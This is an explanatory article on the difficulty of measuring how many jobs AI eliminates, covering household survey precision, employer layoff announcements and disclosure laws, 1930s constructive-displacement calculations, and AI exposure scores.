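The monthly survey is now called the Current Population Survey, and the Census Bureau conducts it for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Interviewers contact each household for four months, stop for eight, and then return for four more. The sample has about 60,000 eligible households, as it did in 1981, although the population it represents has grown by 61 per cent since then. These figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' report to Congress, *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026).

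Fewer of those households now take part. The response rate fell from 90 per cent in 2013 to 82 per cent in February 2020, and to below 70 per cent in 2024 (Miller and Pitts, 2026, *More than Missing Data*). When the federal government shut down in the autumn of 2025, there was no October survey, and the Census Bureau sent no advance letters before the November interviews. The response rate dropped to 64 per cent, which Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys* calls the lowest in recent history.

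By February 2026 the survey's response rate was back on its earlier, declining trend. Miller and Pitts, of the Atlanta Fed, found that this was partly because households that had joined before the shutdown were responding at unusually high rates, which offset weak response among those that joined afterwards. The newer households' response rate was below trend in 12 of 13 comparisons. The older households will all have left the sample by January 2027, and the overall rate will fall further if response among the newer ones does not improve.

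A low response rate makes estimates noisier and may also bias them. Miller and Pitts cite research from 2021 in which people who said they were unemployed or outside the labour force were more likely to be missing from later interviews, so the published unemployment rate may be too low. The 1937 registration had a similar problem, but the Census Bureau now knows which households did not answer and can give more weight to similar ones that did. This works only if the households really are similar. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CPS Response Rates* notes that, under federal guidelines, agencies should plan a study of possible bias whenever they expect a response rate below 80 per cent.

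Opinions differ on how seriously falling response rates have damaged the data. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding Statistical Significance in Monthly Unemployment Data* (2026) compared two months with similar unemployment but different response rates, 73.7 per cent in February 2022 and 67.4 per cent in June 2025. The smallest monthly change in the unemployment rate that counts as statistically significant rose from 0.18 to 0.21 percentage points, which the bank's economists considered a modest loss. The Bureau described much the same loss of precision more starkly, telling Congress that users must now wait two months to detect a change of 0.18 points that they could once have detected in one. *Stakeholders Said Jobs Report Generally Meets Their Needs* (2026), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the Bureau was still meeting its precision goals but that falling response put data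 quality at risk.

The two agencies want to let people answer online. People may describe their job search differently on a screen than to an interviewer, and even a small difference could change the measured unemployment rate. The agencies therefore propose running a second survey of 45,000 households alongside the official one for about 18 months. They estimate that the whole plan would cost about $60 million a year. So far they have run only smaller trials, including one with 16,000 respondents in 2025. The next is planned for July to October 2026, according to the Census Project's *FRN for the Current Population Survey 2026 Field Test* (2026).

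The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calculated that the Bureau's funding had fallen by more than 13 per cent since 2001 after adjusting for inflation. It also reported that the Bureau's commissioner was considering cutting 5,000 households from the sample. The Bureau has told Congress that a larger redesign could help show how AI is affecting the labour force, but the online questionnaire comes first.

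### How small a change can anyone detect?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics calls a change significant if it is too large to attribute to chance at the 90 per cent confidence level. Its *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference in the unemployment rate* reports that the national rate changed significantly in only two months between January 2024 and March 2026, February and July 2024. Yet unemployment rose over much of that period. Economists at the St. Louis Fed recommend looking for changes of at least 0.3 percentage points over three months.

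Berger (2026) calculated in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that unemployment fell by only 0.11 percentage points in November 2026. In October, a change had to reach 0.21 points to be significant, so the November fall, which seemed odd alongside the loss of jobs, may not have been real.

In terms of people, the number of unemployed must change by about 369,000 in a month before the Bureau will call the change significant. For smaller groups, the rate has to move much further. The October 2026 table includes these figures:

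| Group | Unemployment rate (%) | Monthly change needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone aged 16 and over | 4.1 | 0.21 |
| Graduates aged 25 and over | 2.6 | 0.25 |
| Black workers | 6.6 | 0.81 |
| Teenagers aged 16 to 19 | 13.9 | 2.10 |

The table has no separate row for people in their early twenties, who are often looking for their first job after college. The column for 12-month changes is blank because there is no October 2025 figure.

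Single occupations are harder still. Each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from 2,100 twenty years ago. Imagine an occupation with 700,000 people in it, counting those out of work. The survey will reach about 200 of them, and if ten are unemployed, the estimated rate is 5 per cent. The standard error measures how much such an estimate varies by chance from one sample to another. For a simple random sample it is

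√(5 × 95 ÷ 200) ≈ 1.54 percentage points.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Understanding Standard Errors (SEs) and Confidence Intervals* multiplies the standard error by 1.645 to get the margin of error. The margin here is about 2.5 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 2.5 and 7.5 per cent. In the Bureau's example, which covers all graduates aged 25 and over, the margin is only about 0.2 points.

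To look for an effect of AI, an analyst would compare the occupation's unemployment rate at two dates. If the dates are at least 17 months apart, the samples contain different households, and the margin of error for the difference is √2 times the margin for a single month, or about 3.6 percentage points. If AI put some 25,000 of the 700,000 out of work, a comparison of two monthly surveys might therefore not distinguish the change from chance. The real margin is probably wider, since the survey's design is more complicated than a simple random sample. The Bureau of Labor Statistics generally publishes no rate for very small groups. Its *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (2018) sets the monthly minimum at 75,000 people, who would now correspond to about 21 respondents.

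Averaging a year of surveys narrows the margin, though by less than twelve separate samples would, because interviewers keep returning to the same households.

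## Asking workers and employers why jobs were lost

One way to find out how many people have lost their jobs to machines is to ask them. In April 1930, Census Bureau enumerators asked people without work why they were out of a job, or why they had lost their last one. The Bureau grouped the answers under headings, and the heading "industrial policy" included the item "machines introduced or replaced".

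Jerome reported that in Class A, the people who had no job and were looking for one, 4.2 per cent gave a reason that fell under industrial policy. In Class B, the people on layoff who had a job to go back to, only 1.5 per cent did. Across both classes, 113,573 of nearly 3.2 million people gave such a reason. The number who blamed machines must have been smaller, because machines were only one item under the heading. Jerome had expected most technological unemployment to appear in Class A, which makes sense, since a firm that has bought a machine to do someone's work has little reason to call that person back.

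He thought the figures were too low. Over a third of the people gave superficial reasons, such as "no work", which could mean that the employer had bought a machine, lost customers or finished the season's orders. If the people in Class A who gave such reasons had lost their jobs for the same mix of reasons as everyone else, the share under industrial policy would rise from 4.2 to a little over 6 per cent. If machines had replaced all of them, it would be more than 37 per cent, and the answers give no way to narrow that range. The Census Bureau tabulated reasons for idleness again in the special census of January 1931, but by then the slump had probably made people even more likely to answer "no work".

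### What a dismissed worker can know

Jerome also pointed out that people who lose their jobs often cannot know why. In the memorandum that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in 1931, Clague called the worker "a very poor judge of the reasons for his lay-off". To judge correctly, a worker would have to know what equipment the firm had bought, how much it was selling and how many people it would have employed with the old equipment. The 20 people the stove factory dismissed in the slump would have blamed falling orders and left out the machinery.

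Workers at a firm with no new machinery are even less able to tell whether technology cost them their jobs. When a more productive rival drives a firm out of business, Clague wrote, the apparent reason for the shutdown is "almost certain to be largely financial". A box factory, for example, might lose its customers to a mechanised competitor, fall behind on its loan and close when the bank refuses to lend more. The workers would say that the plant closed, and the owner would blame the bank. The machinery that caused the closure would be in another town, at a factory that may be hiring.

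Conversely, a worker who loses a job a week after a machine arrives may blame the machine, even if the firm was about to shrink anyway. Jerome was still probably right that the 1930 figures were too low on balance, because so many respondents gave no real cause and the slump was an obvious explanation.

Because workers were poor judges of why they had lost their jobs, Clague wanted studies of the unemployed to start from particular layoffs. Researchers had often studied people who registered at employment offices or charities, but could seldom sort them clearly by type of unemployment. Employers know much more about a layoff than the people they dismiss, and most of today's figures on AI job losses come from employers.

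### Layoff announcements that cite AI

The best-known count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago company that helps dismissed employees find new work. It collects US employers' announcements of job cuts and classifies them by the reason the employer gives. AI first appeared among the reasons in 2023.

The latest figures, from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026), show that employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026 and cited AI for 20,992 of them. From January to November they cited AI for 142,393 cuts, compared with 54,694 in the same months of 2025. They have cited it for 214,218 cuts since 2023.

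The monthly numbers swing widely. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for May gives the highest number on record. The *Challenger Report* (2025) gives the figure for a year ago, and CME Group (2026), a futures exchange operator, gives the April figure.

| Month | Announced job cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 71,321 | 6,280 | 9 |
| April 2026 | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26 |
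| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40 |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3 |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28 |

The monthly total of job cuts attributed to AI depends heavily on what a few large companies announce and how they explain it. Employers cited AI for fewer than 9,000 cuts in August, September and October combined, but they are unlikely to have nearly stopped replacing people with software in late summer and resumed in November.

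Procter & Gamble, for example, has said it will cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, and it named AI among the reasons. The company announced this plan in November, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, when consumer products companies accounted for 16,807 cuts. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had 15,790 cuts, more than any other state. A single plan that runs until 2030 therefore probably explains much of the month's increase. Some announced cuts never happen, and CME Group advises caution with these figures because they do not separate cuts due soon from those years away.

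A company may also have several reasons for one set of cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas appears to assign each cut a single reason, because the 20,992 cuts for AI and the 25,107 for market and economic conditions add up to the 61 per cent of November's cuts attributed to the two reasons together. If so, a set of cuts made for both reasons has to be counted entirely under one of them.

Even an employer who sincerely cites AI as the reason for job cuts may not mean that AI has replaced the workers. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said of the April figures that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing the money for them. For example, a company that dismisses 500 people to pay for data centres has cut jobs because of AI, but AI isn't doing the work those people did.

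AI's share of all announced cuts can also mislead. It rose from 4.7 per cent in the first 11 months of 2025 to 21 per cent in the same months of 2026, partly because total announced cuts fell by 41 per cent. The federal government announced enormous cuts in 2025 and made far fewer in 2026. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share in 2026 would have been about 12 per cent.

Even if employers' explanations are accepted, the job cuts they attributed to AI are few compared with total unemployment. Employers cited AI for 121,401 cuts between January and October 2026. If everyone affected had already lost their job and was still looking for work, they would have made up 1.7 per cent of the 7.07 million unemployed in October. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market analytics firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the labour data did not show AI replacing workers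 in large numbers.

### New York's checkbox

A company that announces layoffs is speaking partly to investors, who may be pleased to hear that it is modernising. In New York, many employers must also explain large layoffs to the state. They must usually file a notice 90 days before a plant closing or mass layoff (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs*).

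In March 2025 the state's labour department added a compulsory question to the form. According to the National Law Review, it asks whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers tick a box if it did, and must then name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and none attributed layoffs to AI or automation.

If those companies were a random sample and all answered correctly, we could be 95 per cent confident that automation contributed to layoffs at fewer than 2 per cent of such companies. But the question covers far more than AI, so a warehouse that installed conveyors or a shop that installed self-service tills should also tick the box if the equipment contributed to its layoffs. It would be surprising if no technology had contributed to layoffs at any of 160 companies.

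The employers had little to gain from ticking the box, and doing so might have brought bad publicity or trouble with a union. A manager can also sincerely describe almost any layoff as a reorganisation. That none ticked it is therefore better evidence of how employers fill in the form than of what caused the layoffs.

Smaller cuts also don't appear on the form. A mass layoff requires a notice if it affects at least 25 full-time employees who make up at least a third of the site's workforce, or at least 250 at a site of any size. In both cases the job loss must last more than six months. An office of 600 people could dismiss 150 and meet neither test. In Jerome's factory survey, nearly two-thirds of 356 labour-saving changes reduced the crew by fewer than ten men. None of these would have required a mass-layoff notice on its own.

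### New laws and the wording of the question

Other governments are adopting or considering similar rules. A California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 requires extra disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, but leaves the WARN Act's size thresholds and penalties unchanged (Littler, *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*). Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, counted three states with disclosure rules by December.

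*An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), a bill introduced in the New York State Senate that January, would change the state's layoff-notice law to require employers to disclose when AI or automation was "a factor" in the job cuts.

At the stove factory, the machinery was a factor in the 20 layoffs, so the owner would have to disclose it under the New York bill. Under California's rule, he could argue that the slump had caused them. Even if employers answer honestly, they will attribute more layoffs to technology under a rule that covers every contributing factor than under one that covers only the cause.

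Layoff notices leave out people whom a firm never hires. New York's legislature addressed this in June 2026 by passing a separate bill on annual reports. According to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026), businesses with more than 50 employees may have to report how AI affects their hiring and business practices. In August, the bill's sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, as the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) shows.

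The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would go further. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had decided not to fill because of it. The figure for unfilled vacancies would be new, but a manager who leaves a post empty often has both a tight budget and new software, and would have to decide which to report as the reason.

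### Surveys of firms

Surveys can reach firms that have not announced job cuts or filed notice of them. The Census Bureau added questions about AI to its regular business survey in the winter of 2023–24. *The Impact of AI on the Workforce* (Bonney et al., 2024) reports that about 27 per cent of the firms using AI had used it to replace some workers' tasks. Only about 5 per cent said that AI had changed their number of employees, and these firms were split about evenly between increases and decreases.

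AI has improved so much since then that the percentages are out of date, but the gap between tasks and jobs is still useful to understand. If software takes over a tenth of each employee's work, a firm may keep everyone and give them other things to do, or wait until the next slump to lay anyone off.

In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80 per cent of the firms reported that AI had affected neither employment nor productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years. The researchers also surveyed employees, who expected AI to raise employment by 0.5 per cent.

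At a firm of 500 people, a reduction of 0.7 per cent is three or four jobs. The firm could easily cut that many by not replacing people who leave, so it would have no layoff to announce. An anonymous survey is one of the few ways to learn of such a decision, and executives have less reason to slant their answers when their company won't be named.

They may still answer a different question from the one the researchers have in mind. The stove factory employed 100 people during the boom, the same number as before it bought the machinery. If a surveyor had asked the owner whether the machinery had changed the size of his workforce, he could truthfully have said no. But he would have employed 125 people without it, a hypothetical figure that few managers have any reason to work out.

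### Errors in both directions

A hypothetical insurance company shows how these errors combine. It lays off 200 people and publicly attributes all the cuts to AI. That same year, 60 other employees leave, and the company does not replace them.

| Reason for the lost jobs | Jobs | AI does the work | Included in the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software now processes the claims | 80 | Yes | Yes |
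| The company has lost customers | 70 | No | Yes |
| The company needs money for computing | 50 | No | Yes |
| Software does the work of people who left | 60 | Yes | No |

AI has displaced 140 jobs, but the company attributes 200 to it in its announcement. If the company doesn't tick the box on its state notice, the official record will show none. If it also uses its lower costs to take business from a smaller insurer and that insurer closes, the insurer will give a financial reason, and neither record will connect the closure with AI.

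The 120 layoffs wrongly attributed to AI outnumber the 60 jobs that the announcement leaves out, but the reverse could easily be true at other companies. A company that only stops hiring will announce nothing. Counts based on announcements can therefore be too high for layoffs caused by AI and still be too low for all jobs lost to it.

The errors may also change over time, which would make even the trend unreliable. Companies have more reason to cite AI when investors reward them for adopting it, and more reason to keep quiet when the public is angry about lost jobs or a new law makes disclosure costly. Earlier in the year, mostly technology companies cited AI, but in November insurers and makers of consumer goods cited it in large numbers. AI may have begun to replace workers in those industries, or the explanation may have become more acceptable there.

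Challenger, Gray & Christmas' count of hiring plans omits the hires that companies decide against, because a company that chooses not to hire ten junior analysts has no plan to announce. Employers announced plans for 678,188 hires from January to November, but about 72 per cent of these were seasonal jobs.

### Reasons to keep collecting the reports

Despite these errors, there is a good case for continuing to collect employers' explanations, partly because they are available quickly. Challenger, Gray & Christmas published its November figures on 3 December, whereas detecting a change in a single occupation may take many months of household survey interviews.

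Announcements and notices also identify particular employers, which national statistics do not. Clague advised starting from a layoff, which requires knowing where one has happened. Researchers can learn this from an announcement that cites AI, even if they later discover that the company had other reasons. Procter & Gamble's plan could be especially useful because most of the cuts may not have happened yet, which would give researchers time to record what the employees do and which software the company is introducing.

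Even a false or incomplete answer can be useful if there is another to compare it with. Suppose a company tells investors that AI let it cut 300 jobs, but leaves the automation box unticked on its state notice for the same layoff. The contradiction doesn't prove why the jobs were cut, but it gives a labour department good reason to ask for the company's staffing plans and production records.

Workers' answers are useful in a similar way. A claims clerk may not know why the company cut staff in March, but she knows whether software had begun to process her claims and whether her managers had asked her to correct its mistakes. The 1930 census asked people why they were unemployed, which many could not know. More of them could have described what had happened to their work, but the census did not ask.

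## Calculating jobs saved from output per worker

Anyone who knows a firm's output and workforce can estimate how many people it would have employed with its old equipment. The stove factory would have needed 125 people during the boom instead of 100, so the machinery saved 25 jobs. Jerome called this constructive displacement, the number of extra workers an older technique would have needed, whether or not the employer laid anyone off.

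Constructive displacement can be large even where employment is growing. The Bell telephone companies increased their operators from 118,470 in 1921 to 143,979 in 1930, even as more customers got dial telephones. They would have needed another 69,421 operators to handle the 1930 calls at the 1921 output per operator. In Jerome's survey of factories, 356 labour-saving changes cut crews by 5,572 men. The old methods would have needed 8,633 more men than the new ones to produce as much as the crews did after the changes.

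### Four answers from the same figures

Employment equals output, P, multiplied by the labour requirement, L, which here is the number of workers needed for one unit. If the labour requirement falls from L₀ to L₁, each unit takes L₀ − L₁ fewer workers. To calculate the number of jobs saved, an investigator multiplies this difference by either the earlier output, P₀, or the later one, P₁. The investigator can also compare the first and last years directly, which Jerome called a fixed base, or compare each year with the one before and add up the results. Jerome tried all four combinations on an imaginary industry.

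| Year | Workers | Output (P) | Workers per unit (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1928 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.05 |
| 1929 | 150 | 6,000 | 0.025 |

Employment in this industry never fell, and by 1929 it had risen by 50. The constructive displacement is nevertheless 450, 75, 250 or 100.

| Years compared | Output used | Formula | Jobs saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 and 1929 | Later | P₁(L₀ − L₁) | 6,000 × 0.075 = 450 |
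| 1927 and 1929 | Earlier | P₀(L₀ − L₁) | 1,000 × 0.075 = 75 |
| Each year and the one before | Later | Sum of Pₜ(Lₜ₋₁ − Lₜ) | 2,000 × 0.05 + 6,000 × 0.025 = 250 |
| Each year and the one before | Earlier | Sum of Pₜ₋₁(Lₜ₋₁ − Lₜ) | 1,000 × 0.05 + 2,000 × 0.025 = 100 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. The answers differ because output and the labour requirement changed together, as the change in employment between 1927 and 1929 shows:

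P₁L₁ − P₀L₀ = (P₁ − P₀)L₀ − P₀(L₀ − L₁) − (P₁ − P₀)(L₀ − L₁)

50 = 500 − 75 − 375

With the old technique, the 5,000 extra units would have required 500 more workers. The new technique saved 75 workers on the original 1,000 units and 375 on the extra 5,000. Those 375 jobs would have existed only if output had grown and the technique had stayed the same, so they depend on both changes. Multiplying the labor saved per unit by the 1929 output counts all 375 as displaced by the technique, which gives 450 jobs displaced and 500 created by growth. Multiplying by the 1927 output instead subtracts the 375 from the jobs created by growth, which gives 75 displaced and 125 created. Both methods show employment rising by 50.

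Comparing each year with the one before leaves fewer jobs to assign, but it makes the result depend on the order of events, even when the industry starts and finishes in the same state. If output had reached 6,000 in 1928, before the technique changed, both year-to-year formulas would give 450. If the technique had made its whole improvement in 1928, while output was still 1,000, both would give 75.

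### Six tyre factories

The choice of formula also matters with real data. Stern (1933), in *Labor Productivity in the Automobile Tire Industry*, recorded the output and working hours of six factories that made between 44 and 60 per cent of American tyres. From 1922 to 1929, their output rose from 295 million to 802 million pounds of rubber and fabric, and production workers' hours rose from 26.2 million to 35.2 million. The labour needed per thousand pounds fell by about half, from 89 hours to 44.

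Jerome applied his four formulas to these records. He printed the results as numbers of workers, but recalculating them from Stern's yearly figures shows that they are thousands of man-hours. If the largest result were a number of workers, it would equal almost four-fifths of the six factories' 1929 workforce. The last column of the table converts the hours into jobs, assuming a full-time worker works 2,000 hours a year.

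| Years compared | Output used | Thousand man-hours saved | Approximate full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 and 1929 | Later | 35,888 | 17,900 |
| 1922 and 1929 | Earlier | 13,215 | 6,600 |
| Each year and the one before | Later | 23,826 | 11,900 |
| Each year and the one before | Earlier | 20,684 | 10,300 |

The unit of output affects the result as much as the formula does. Stern preferred to measure output by weight because the average tyre grew from 16 pounds in 1922 to 21 pounds in 1929. If he had counted tyres instead, output per man-hour would have risen by about half rather than doubling, and the largest figure in the table would have been 18.8 million man-hours, not 35.9 million. A heavier tyre takes more work to build, but probably not in proportion to its weight, so the best figure may lie between the two.

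Stern made his own estimate for 1922 to 1931, comparing each year with the one before. He applied each year's saving to the smaller of the two years' outputs. This is cautious because it counts savings only on the amount that the factories made in both years. His total was 28.2 million man-hours. A direct comparison of 1922 with 1931, using the 1922 output, gave 16.5 million. Stern preferred the larger figure because the direct comparison ignored the years in between, including those of highest output, when each improvement saved the most labour.

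### Does a nearer base year help?

Stern found another reason to avoid distant comparisons in an anonymous 1830 pamphlet about machinery. Its writer calculated that carrying London's piped water by hand would have taken 800,000 people, about four times the number of able-bodied men in the city. Delivering even one gallon to each house would have taken 12,000. But without pipes London could not have grown to a twentieth of its size, so 600 carriers would have been plenty. The pipes had "displaced" either 800,000 people or a few hundred, depending on what one imagined London would have been like without them.

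*Changes in Mechanization in Selected Manufacturing Industries* (Jerome, 1934) includes a similar calculation for steel by Jerome's colleague Meredith Givens. The steel output of 1929 would have required about 1.25 million men with the techniques of 1890 and about 800,000 with those of 1900. The industry employed 400,000. Givens thought it absurd to conclude that so many workers had been displaced, because steel employment had kept growing until 1929 except in depressions, and nobody could have sold eight times as much steel without better techniques.

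For this reason Jerome usually preferred to compare each year with the one before. He argued that output and productivity influence each other, and that this distorts a comparison less if the two years are close together. He also preferred to multiply by the later year's output, for a reason he took from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' study of electric lamps. In that study, *Technological Changes and Employment in the Electric-Lamp Industry*, Bowden (1933) pointed out that manufacturers in large industries plan a year's production to meet expected demand. Improvements made during the year hardly affect that demand, so every lamp made in the year counts towards the saving.

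This is reasonable for a single year, but Jerome's method adds up many years, long enough for cheaper production to raise sales. Between 1920 and 1931, manufacturers cut the list prices of the most common lamps by about 43 per cent. Bowden's records let us test how much this matters. From 1920 to 1929, the output of the assembly plants rose from 362 million to 644 million lamps, while their labour fell from 36.1 million to 16.0 million man-hours.

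If customers would have bought all the extra lamps at the old prices, the improvements eliminated 22,931 jobs, because the plants would have needed that many more workers in 1929 with the methods of 1920. If cheaper production caused all the growth in sales, the plants would otherwise have kept making 362 million lamps, and the improvements eliminated only the roughly 9,600 jobs that actually disappeared. The year-to-year method gives 14,787, which is correct only if about 39 per cent of the extra sales would have happened anyway. The method does not include an estimate of that share.

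Jerome was therefore right that year-to-year figures are usually less exaggerated, but they can still be badly wrong. Monthly figures would have the same fault, because they would still treat sales that resulted from earlier price cuts as growth that would have happened anyway. Bowden recognised the problem and called 22,931 an overestimate. He kept 1920 as the base until output had passed its 1920 level and then compared each year with the one before, which gave 16,049.

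For tyres, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. If the six factories would have sold as much rubber in 1929 without the improvements, the improvements eliminated 35.9 million man-hours of work. If they would have sold no more than in 1922, the improvements created 9.0 million. Neither extreme is likely. The number of registered cars more than doubled over those years, which would have raised sales in any case, but the average value of a tyre and tube also fell from $17.91 in 1921 to $9.63 in 1929.

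### What else the calculation leaves out

Labour-saving machines create work for the people who build and repair them. Jerome noted that a change which saves labour in one process may create work elsewhere, so its effect depends on whether one looks at the process, the plant, all of manufacturing or the whole chain from raw material to customer. In Bowden's example, the first power stations depended on selling current for lamps, and the electricity industry that grew from them came to employ more people than lamp-making. A calculation confined to lamp factories omits both the jobs gained in electricity and the jobs lost in making kerosene and gas lights.

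The labour requirement can also fall without new machinery. Suppose one tyre factory makes 1,000 tyres a day with 100 workers and another makes 1,000 with 200. The second closes, and the first doubles its workforce and takes over its sales. The industry now makes the same 2,000 tyres with 200 workers instead of 300, so the constructive displacement is 100, although nobody has bought a new machine. Something like this happened between 1921 and 1929, when the number of tyre factories fell from 178 to 91.

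Stern found another cause in the way factories organised the work. Engineers broke each job into its smallest movements and told workers to follow the result exactly, and the factories set conveyors to the same pace. Managers admitted that in the most recent year these "motion time studies" had raised output per man-hour more than anything else. Jerome warned that figures for constructive displacement also include the effects of mergers, new chemical processes and more skilful or harder work. They are therefore not a count of jobs taken by machines.

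The formulas can also miss real displacement. In 1922 a cord tyre lasted a little over 8,000 miles, and by 1930 or 1931 an ordinary tyre lasted between 15,000 and 20,000. Motorists bought 2.03 replacement tyres per registered car in 1927 and only 1.43 in 1931, a drop Stern attributed mainly to better tyres. More durable products eliminate factory jobs just as faster machines do, but this loss appears in the figures as a fall in output, so the formulas count none of it as technological displacement.

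### From past savings to a forecast

Jerome also made estimates for particular machines by multiplying the number in use by the average number of men each one replaced. For example, 12,000 electric trucks were moving goods around factories in June 1928, and each did the work of about three men, so their constructive displacement was 36,000 men.

He then tried to estimate the jobs that a machine might eliminate in future. Cotton mills wind yarn onto spools and then lay hundreds of threads side by side on a beam, ready for weaving. Some mills had bought an automatic spooler and high-speed warper, a combination of machines that did both steps with about half the labour. About 7 per cent of mill workers did this work, and Jerome assumed that a fifth of mills either had the machines already or could not use them to advantage. He multiplied the share of workers in the task by the share of labour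 saved and by the share of mills that could still adopt the machines:

0.07 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.028

General adoption would therefore reduce the industry's labour by another 2.8 per cent, or about 12,500 workers. Jerome considered the example unimportant in itself, but he thought such estimates would become more useful as information about occupations improved.

He assumes that the mills keep making the same amount of cloth, and he doesn't specify when they would adopt the machines. A mill that could use them might wait decades to buy them. Jerome knew of such a delay in the tyre industry, where a newer way of making inner tubes produced more than four times as much per man-hour as the old one. Manufacturers had been very slow to switch because they would have had to scrap expensive equipment that still worked.

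### AI exposure scores

An AI exposure score measures how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 OpenAI-led paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), Eloundou's team started with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Human raters and an AI model then judged whether access to a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would cut the time for each task by at least half without lowering quality.

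One version of the score gives a task 1 point if the language model alone could do it, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks. Suppose a bookkeeper spends 40 per cent of the week entering invoices, which scores 1, 30 per cent preparing reports, which scores 0.5, and 30 per cent on the phone with customers, which scores 0. The bookkeeper's exposure, weighted by time, is 55 per cent.

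This has the same structure as Jerome's forecast, with one part missing.

| Part of the forecast | Cotton mills | 2023 AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work in the task | 7 per cent of workers | Share of the occupation's tasks |
| Labour saved | About 50 per cent | At least 50 per cent, to count as exposed |
| Share of employers able to adopt | Four-fifths | Not included |

If AI halves the time needed for exposed work and every employer adopts it, an exposure of 55 per cent means that the same bookkeeping will take 27.5 per cent less labour, not that 55 per cent of bookkeepers will lose their jobs. If only 40 per cent of employers adopt it, the reduction is 11 per cent. If cheaper bookkeeping leads small firms to buy more of it, employment may fall by less or even rise. The 2023 paper's most widely quoted result, that 80 per cent of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed,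 also describes tasks and does not forecast job losses.

Earlier researchers had used other evidence. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) lists expert ratings of whole occupations in 2017, benchmark tests of what AI could do in 2018, and a 2020 method that matched the wording of patents to job tasks. Each gave an occupation a fixed score, although AI kept changing. The 2023 raters had GPT-4 in mind, and by one index that Lund and colleagues cite, the capability of the best models has risen by about 26 per cent since then.

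Rating tasks one by one also fails to show when a machine can take over neighbouring steps together, as the cotton machines did with two. In a 2026 model by Mert Demirer and others, summarised by Lund and colleagues, AI carries out a run of adjacent steps and firms combine the remaining steps into new jobs. Two occupations with equal scores could then face very different risks, depending on whether their exposed tasks come one after another or are scattered among tasks that only a person can do.

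### Scores based on what people use AI for

Newer scores are meant to supply the missing information about adoption. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published a measure called observed exposure. It starts with the 2023 ratings but counts a task as covered only if there is enough work-related use for it in Claude's records. Tasks that people hand over entirely to Claude get full weight, and tasks they work on with it get half. The researchers then average the tasks in each occupation, weighted by the time workers spend on them.

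These scores differ greatly from the earlier ones. In computer and mathematical occupations, a language model could in theory speed up 94 per cent of the work, but Claude covered only 33 per cent. The 2023 ratings count authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but the researchers had not seen anyone use Claude for it. Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75 per cent of their work. About 30 per cent of workers, including cooks and bartenders, had an observed exposure of zero.

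Claude's users are not representative of the workforce, however. Yin and Ogut report that computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4 per cent of US employment but 32 per cent of conversations on the consumer version of Claude and 52 per cent of those through its business channel. Food preparation workers account for 8.8 per cent of employment but 0.7 per cent of conversations. A task may therefore appear rarely in the records because AI helps little with it or because the people who do it seldom use Claude.

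Yin and Ogut built ten versions of a usage-based score, changing only the source of the conversations and keeping the task ratings and employment data the same. The sources were several releases of Claude data and one from Microsoft's Copilot. The estimated relation between exposure and employment after 2022 varied by a factor of 1.9. When they replaced Claude's consumer conversations with business ones, the estimate changed sign. Adjusting the scores to match each occupation's share of national employment cut the Copilot estimate by 42 per cent. The same adjustment cut the Claude estimate by 93 per cent, which left it indistinguishable from zero.

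Such errors could be costly if governments used the scores to decide whom to help. In a hypothetical $10 billion retraining programme, allocating money by a ranking based on conversations would send 39 per cent of it to occupations that do not count as exposed after the adjustment. Yin and Ogut also point out that conversation records mostly show AI helping people who still have jobs, since a claims clerk replaced by software, for example, stops asking a chatbot for help with claims.

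### How far the scores agree

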